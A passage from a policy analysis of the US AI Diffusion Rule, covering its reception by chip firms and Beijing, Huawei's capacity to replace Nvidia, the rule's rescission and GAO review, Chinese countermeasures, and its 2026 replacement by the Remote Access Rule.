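This number is hard to believe. Harithas cites SemiAnalysis data showing that the United States and the 18 allies had more than 75 percent of the world's AI data-centre capacity. Even if American firms had lost every sale elsewhere, they would have lost about a quarter of the market by that measure. The losses could have grown, though. SemiAnalysis expected data-centre capacity in Malaysia alone to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027.

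Buchanan answered that demand for AI chips was so high that Nvidia had "done just fine". He said this more than a month before companies had to comply with the rule, so Nvidia's results could not show much about the rule's effects. Patel thought some sales would be lost for good, because the West didn't have enough data centres to take all the chips that would have gone elsewhere. Goodrich suggested watching what companies told their shareholders. He said some had previously called a regulation catastrophic in public and then told investors it would have no effect.

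### What the companies wanted and what Beijing wanted

The companies and China's Ministry of Commerce agreed that the rule was rushed and would cost American firms sales, but they disagreed about what US policy should achieve. Glueck (2025), in *America Last?*, wrote that there was "no daylight" between the technology industry and China hawks on the importance of beating China in AI. Nolan reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress that Huawei would build the world's AI data centres if American companies had to retreat.

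Unlike the ministry, the companies wanted American technology to dominate world markets. Microsoft supported strict conditions for data-centre operators, while the ministry objected to US interference in other countries' dealings with China. If the companies were right, the rule would have helped Chinese suppliers. Smith said Beijing was already citing the rule to present itself as the more reliable long-term partner for AI infrastructure, according to Quartz.

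### Could Chinese chips have filled the gap?

Chinese commentators and American executives predicted that the rule would help China's chipmakers. Estevez denied that US controls were speeding up China's drive for self-reliance, saying the drive had begun before the controls. Harithas gives more weight to the 2019 sanctions on Huawei and ZTE, which he says pushed Beijing into a much larger effort. But to replace Nvidia in the capped countries, China would have needed good chips, enough of them to export, and foreign customers willing to switch.

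In early 2025 it was far from having these. According to Harithas, Huawei's Ascend 910B was at least five times slower than Nvidia's best chip. Of 263 AI models with known hardware, only two had been trained on Ascend chips. By Anthropic's figures, the newer 910C was two and a half times as fast as Nvidia's A100 from 2020, but it was less than a third as fast as Nvidia's GB200 and did only half as much work per watt. Customers would also have had to move from Nvidia's CUDA software to Huawei's, and Goodrich doubted that many companies outside the United States and China had the skills to do so. He said nobody had found a large data centre outside China that ran on Chinese chips.

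Estimates of Huawei's output varied widely. SemiAnalysis projected 1.8 million Ascend chips by the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million AI chips in American data centres. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS under Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. The larger figure may include chips made in earlier years, but on either estimate China had few to export.

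Huawei's factories were improving, however. Anthropic wrote that only 20 percent of Huawei's 910B chips came out free of defects, with no progress since 2020. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), in *Silent Saboteurs*, had already cited a Financial Times report that the figure for Ascend chips had risen from 20 to 40 percent in a year, which doubles the number of usable chips made from the same material. They considered high-bandwidth memory a harder limit. Huawei had bought this memory from South Korea and stockpiled it before the US controls of December 2024.

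Later evidence still shows a large gap. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that the best American chips were about four times as capable as China's best. *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) adds that American designs probably outnumbered Chinese ones by about a hundred to one. Chhabra was arguing for tighter controls, but the research group Epoch AI, a more independent source, also found a large gap. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

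China could export AI chips despite a shortage at home. Goodrich suggested that Chinese companies could use more Nvidia H20s at home and send some Huawei chips to a few prominent projects abroad. China can also compete with AI models instead of chips. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 and charged about 4 percent of OpenAI's price for a comparable one, according to Goujon and colleagues. A company in Brazil, for example, can run such a model on American chips.

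So Huawei probably could not have replaced Nvidia in the capped countries by the end of 2026. But the companies also predicted that years of caps would drive customers away, and nobody can test that prediction. BIS never enforced the caps, so buyers in India and Malaysia never had to choose between waiting for Nvidia and trying Huawei. Guaranteed foreign demand might have helped Huawei expand, or its lack of memory and chipmaking equipment might have held it back anyway.

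The rule's defenders weren't proved right either, since American companies kept their lead abroad without it. Heim had said the rule's most likely failure would come from assuming that China's weakness in 2025 would last. He wanted the government to watch Chinese exports and loosen the limits if Huawei began to catch up.

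## What became of the rule, and of China's threat?

On 16 January 2025, three days after promising "necessary measures" against the AI Diffusion Rule, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would examine complaints from Chinese makers of mature-node chips, the older and simpler kind found in cars and appliances. The chipmakers accused American competitors of using Biden administration subsidies to sell such chips in China at unfairly low prices. The ministry gave the subsidies as its reason, and the Diffusion Rule did not cover mature-node chips, although the timing looked like retaliation.

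China had responded much more directly to the previous US export controls. On 3 December 2024, a day after the US announced new controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. In February and April 2025, it also put export controls on other metals, including seven rare earths. It cited national security and non-proliferation, but both rounds came within days of new US tariffs, which explain the timing much better than the Diffusion Rule does.

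### The withdrawal and the Huawei guidance

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two reasons: the rule would have "stifled American innovation" with burdensome requirements, and it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The chip industry had made the first complaint, and Microsoft and China's Foreign Ministry had said something similar to the second about the tiers, though BIS did not mention Beijing's protests. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his officials not to enforce the rule, and BIS promised to replace it later.

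BIS published three guidance documents the same day. As the research company Kharon describes them, one listed 11 warning signs that a buyer might be diverting chips. Another warned that supplying chips or cloud services to train Chinese companies' AI models might require a licence if the supplier knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

The third document concerned Huawei's Ascend chips. US export rules forbid anyone to deal in goods they know were made or shipped in violation of those rules. BIS reasoned that China's advanced chips were probably made with American technology and without the necessary licence, so anyone who handled one risked breaking US law. Kharon notes that handling included storing or servicing the chips. According to the law firm Crowell (2025), the guidance named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D and applied to people of any nationality.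 The Diffusion Rule had already implied something similar by covering foreign-made chips, but BIS now said it openly and addressed the warning to Huawei's customers.

China called the guidance "unilateral bullying", as Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips* (2025) reports. BIS kept the guidance but then softened its press release, which had originally said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls.

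On 19 May the ministry said that the reworded announcement was still discriminatory and would distort the market, according to *China Urges U.S. to Stop Undercutting Trade Talks with AI Chip Guidance* (Li, 2025). It also accused Washington of undermining the trade talks held in Geneva earlier that month. After those talks, the United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145 percent to 30 percent, and China cut its own to 10 percent (Fortune, 2025).

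On 21 May the ministry went further, warning that any organisation or individual who helped carry out the US measures might be violating China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and would bear "corresponding legal liabilities" (Wang, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). This 2021 law forbids people and companies from helping to implement foreign measures that discriminate against China. According to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025), the law gives Beijing broad discretion to penalise companies for obeying US restrictions.

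This threat was more concrete than January's because China named a law and the people who might be punished under it. A Malaysian data-centre company with customers in both countries could break US rules by buying Ascend chips, or Chinese law by refusing them. In practice, the Chinese law was easier to get around, because the company could say it preferred Nvidia's chips for their speed, and Beijing would have struggled to prove otherwise.

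### The chip investigation and rare earths

In September 2025 the ministry opened an "anti-discrimination investigation" into US measures against China's chip industry. Of all the steps China took that year, this one was the most closely related to the subject of the Diffusion Rule. The ministry said that US export controls and investigations under Section 301, the US law behind many of the tariffs on China, were holding back China's development of advanced computing chips and AI. The Diffusion Rule would fit this description, but so would every US chip control since 2022, and BIS had stopped enforcing the rule four months earlier. The ministry said any penalties would depend on "actual circumstances".

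The rare-earth controls of 9 October 2025 were much more powerful. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and China refines most of the world's supply. The controls would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to export many goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value. They also covered some foreign goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology. China had long condemned the United States for this kind of long-arm jurisdiction.

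MOFCOM said the purpose was to keep medium and heavy rare earths out of military uses and to meet China's non-proliferation obligations. When a reporter asked about President Trump's threat to respond with a 100 percent tariff, the ministry accused Washington of a "double standard". It said that the US control list had more than 3,000 items and China's only about 900, and that some US controls applied to foreign goods with any American content.

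The ministry also complained about a "string of new restrictive measures" Washington had introduced in the 20 days after trade talks in Madrid. These included the Affiliates Rule, which extended US export restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. That was a much more likely trigger than the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had abandoned in May. When the ministry wanted to retaliate openly, it named the cause, as it did in the same set of answers when it described new port fees on American-linked ships as "countermeasures" against US port fees on Chinese ships.

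After Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, China suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026. The two governments have since extended their trade truce, but their November 2026 summit brought no new agreement on rare earths, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

### Why the rule was still law

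BIS had announced the end of the Diffusion Rule in a press release, but an agency can repeal a regulation only by issuing another one. BIS did not issue one for 18 months, so the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US regulations in force. The web version of the press release said the Commerce Department had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said it had "initiated" one.

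In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to examine the announcement under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule takes effect, and Congress can then vote to strike it down. BIS had not sent the press release to Congress or GAO.

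GAO's decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026) found that Congress had nothing to review yet in the repeal, because it was still only a plan. But it found that the order not to enforce was itself a rule under the Act, and that BIS should have submitted it.

The law defines a rule broadly, as an agency statement that applies in the future and implements or prescribes policy. GAO concluded that the press release fit this definition because BIS used it to tell every exporter that it would no longer apply the Diffusion Rule. Commerce argued that the announcement was just a first step toward a repeal, but GAO disagreed because BIS had not asked for comments on the order or presented it as a draft.

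Commerce also argued that it was only exercising routine discretion over enforcement. The Act exempts internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders. GAO compared the case with the Education Department's 2023 decision to delay penalties for missed student loan payments. Borrowers still owed the money and interest kept accruing, so their obligations had not changed. BIS, by contrast, had suspended the Diffusion Rule's licensing and reporting requirements for everyone. Commerce had told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to argue that outsiders were unaffected.

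GAO's decision did not bring the caps back. GAO cannot order an agency to enforce a rule, and Congress could have struck down the policy only with Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. But the decision made the legal risk for exporters clearer. The law firm Pillsbury advised them to keep checking their shipments against the Diffusion Rule, since the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. A later administration could, in theory, have pursued a company for sales that BIS had said it would ignore.

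### Chinese countermeasures in 2026

China used some of its legal tools against the United States in 2026, but over other disputes. On 2 May the ministry issued its first order under a 2021 regulation against foreign laws that reach into China. According to the law firm Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), the order forbade people and companies in China to comply with US sanctions on five Chinese oil refineries accused of trading with Iran. This showed that Beijing was willing to follow a threat like the one it made in May 2025 with a formal order.

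In June the US Commerce Department moved to close what it called loopholes in its chip controls. China's Commerce Ministry urged Washington to correct its "erroneous practices", but the Global Times article *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reports no threat of countermeasures.

On 5 August China announced a larger package of countermeasures. It tightened controls on exports of drones and drone parts to the United States, opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers, and put six American entities on a countermeasure list, according to *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (Yu, 2026). The ministry blamed the US Federal Communications Commission for restrictions on Chinese routers, drones, undersea cables and other equipment, according to Zhao (2026, in Chinese). It also blamed the Department of Homeland Security for adding more than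 40 Chinese entities to a forced-labour blacklist on 31 July, a day after a video call between the two countries' trade negotiators. Its explanation did not mention AI chips. The spokesperson called the package restrained and warned that China would retaliate further if Washington introduced new restrictions.

### The Remote Access Rule

Washington did so three months later. BIS released the Remote Access Rule on 16 November 2026, as Trump was leaving for Asia, and it took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. Like the Diffusion Rule, it was an interim final rule.

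During the 18-month gap, billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for many of those shipments, but it would have let some through under the national caps. US officials had also been looking into whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had diverted chips to China. The suspicion remains unproven, and Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

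The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement, the national caps and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept two parts: the licence exception that lets companies receive chips for manufacturing, and the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule, which is the kind of long-arm jurisdiction the Chinese ministry had complained about.

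BIS restored the licence requirements for the countries it had covered before 2025, such as the Gulf states and Vietnam. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with an American parent are exempt in these five countries if the exporter reports the shipments. A Malaysian data-centre operator therefore needs a licence for chips that an American-owned competitor in Malaysia can buy without one. BIS can add more countries, and it threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

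The most important new control covers renting computing power, which Chinese companies had used to get around the limits on buying chips. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the data centre receiving them will supply more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. At 15,800 TPP each, that is about 760 H100s, less than 2 percent of the old national cap.

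BIS closed some obvious ways around the limit. It counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large Chinese customer among them. An operator that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips also needs a licence once it passes the limit. Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case, so this is not an outright ban.

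Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. ByteDance could therefore rent any number of chips abroad to recommend videos to its users, but a data centre would need a licence to rent it more than 760 H100s for training a chatbot.

The two rules affect different buyers very differently:

| Buyer or use | AI Diffusion Rule | Remote Access Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Local company in Poland, India or Switzerland | National cap | No licence for ordinary purchases |
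| Local company in Malaysia or Brazil | National cap | Licence |
| American company's data centre in Malaysia | Licence or approved-operator status | No licence, but reporting |
| Local company in the Gulf states | National cap | Licence, as before 2025 |
| Renting chips to a Chinese company to train frontier models | Barred for allied buyers and approved operators without BIS's agreement | Licence above 12 million TPP |
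| Renting chips to a Chinese company to run finished models | Allowed | Licence above 12 million TPP |

(The Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders would have applied in all of these countries.)

The new rule restricts far fewer countries, but it is stricter on Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Poland, India and Switzerland got what Microsoft had asked for. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Chinese developer could still have rented thousands of chips in Malaysia to run its models, but it now needs a licence from BIS to do so.

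### The new threat

On 17 November, two days before the rule took effect, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the same day that China "will take countermeasures" if Washington insisted on going its own way, as translated in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

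Much of the statement repeated the charges of January 2025. The ministry added a complaint that the United States had departed from the "important consensus" between Trump and Xi. It no longer claimed a violation of multilateral trade rules, and it did not cite American companies. Its charge that the United States was interfering in China's trade with other countries fits the new rule better than the old one, because the new rule directly restricts what a Malaysian data centre may sell to a Chinese customer.

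The threat became firmer but also more conditional. The "necessary measures" of January 2025 could have meant almost anything, including further protests. "Countermeasures" is more specific, and the ministry used that word for the package of August 2026. The Chinese wording changed too, from *biyao cuoshi* (necessary measures) in the January statement to *fanzhi cuoshi* (countermeasures) in the text published by the news site Phoenix (2026). But the January promise was unconditional, while the ministry now gave Washington a chance to back down and said it hoped to settle the matter through talks.

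Washington did not back down before the rule took effect, so, read literally, the condition was met within two days. The presidents' meeting that day was friendly, and Xi spoke of the need to "manage differences", but Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. On 20 November, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new chip restrictions among the strains on US-China relations. Data centres that already served Chinese companies still had almost three months to apply for a licence, which also gave Beijing time to see how many licences BIS would grant.
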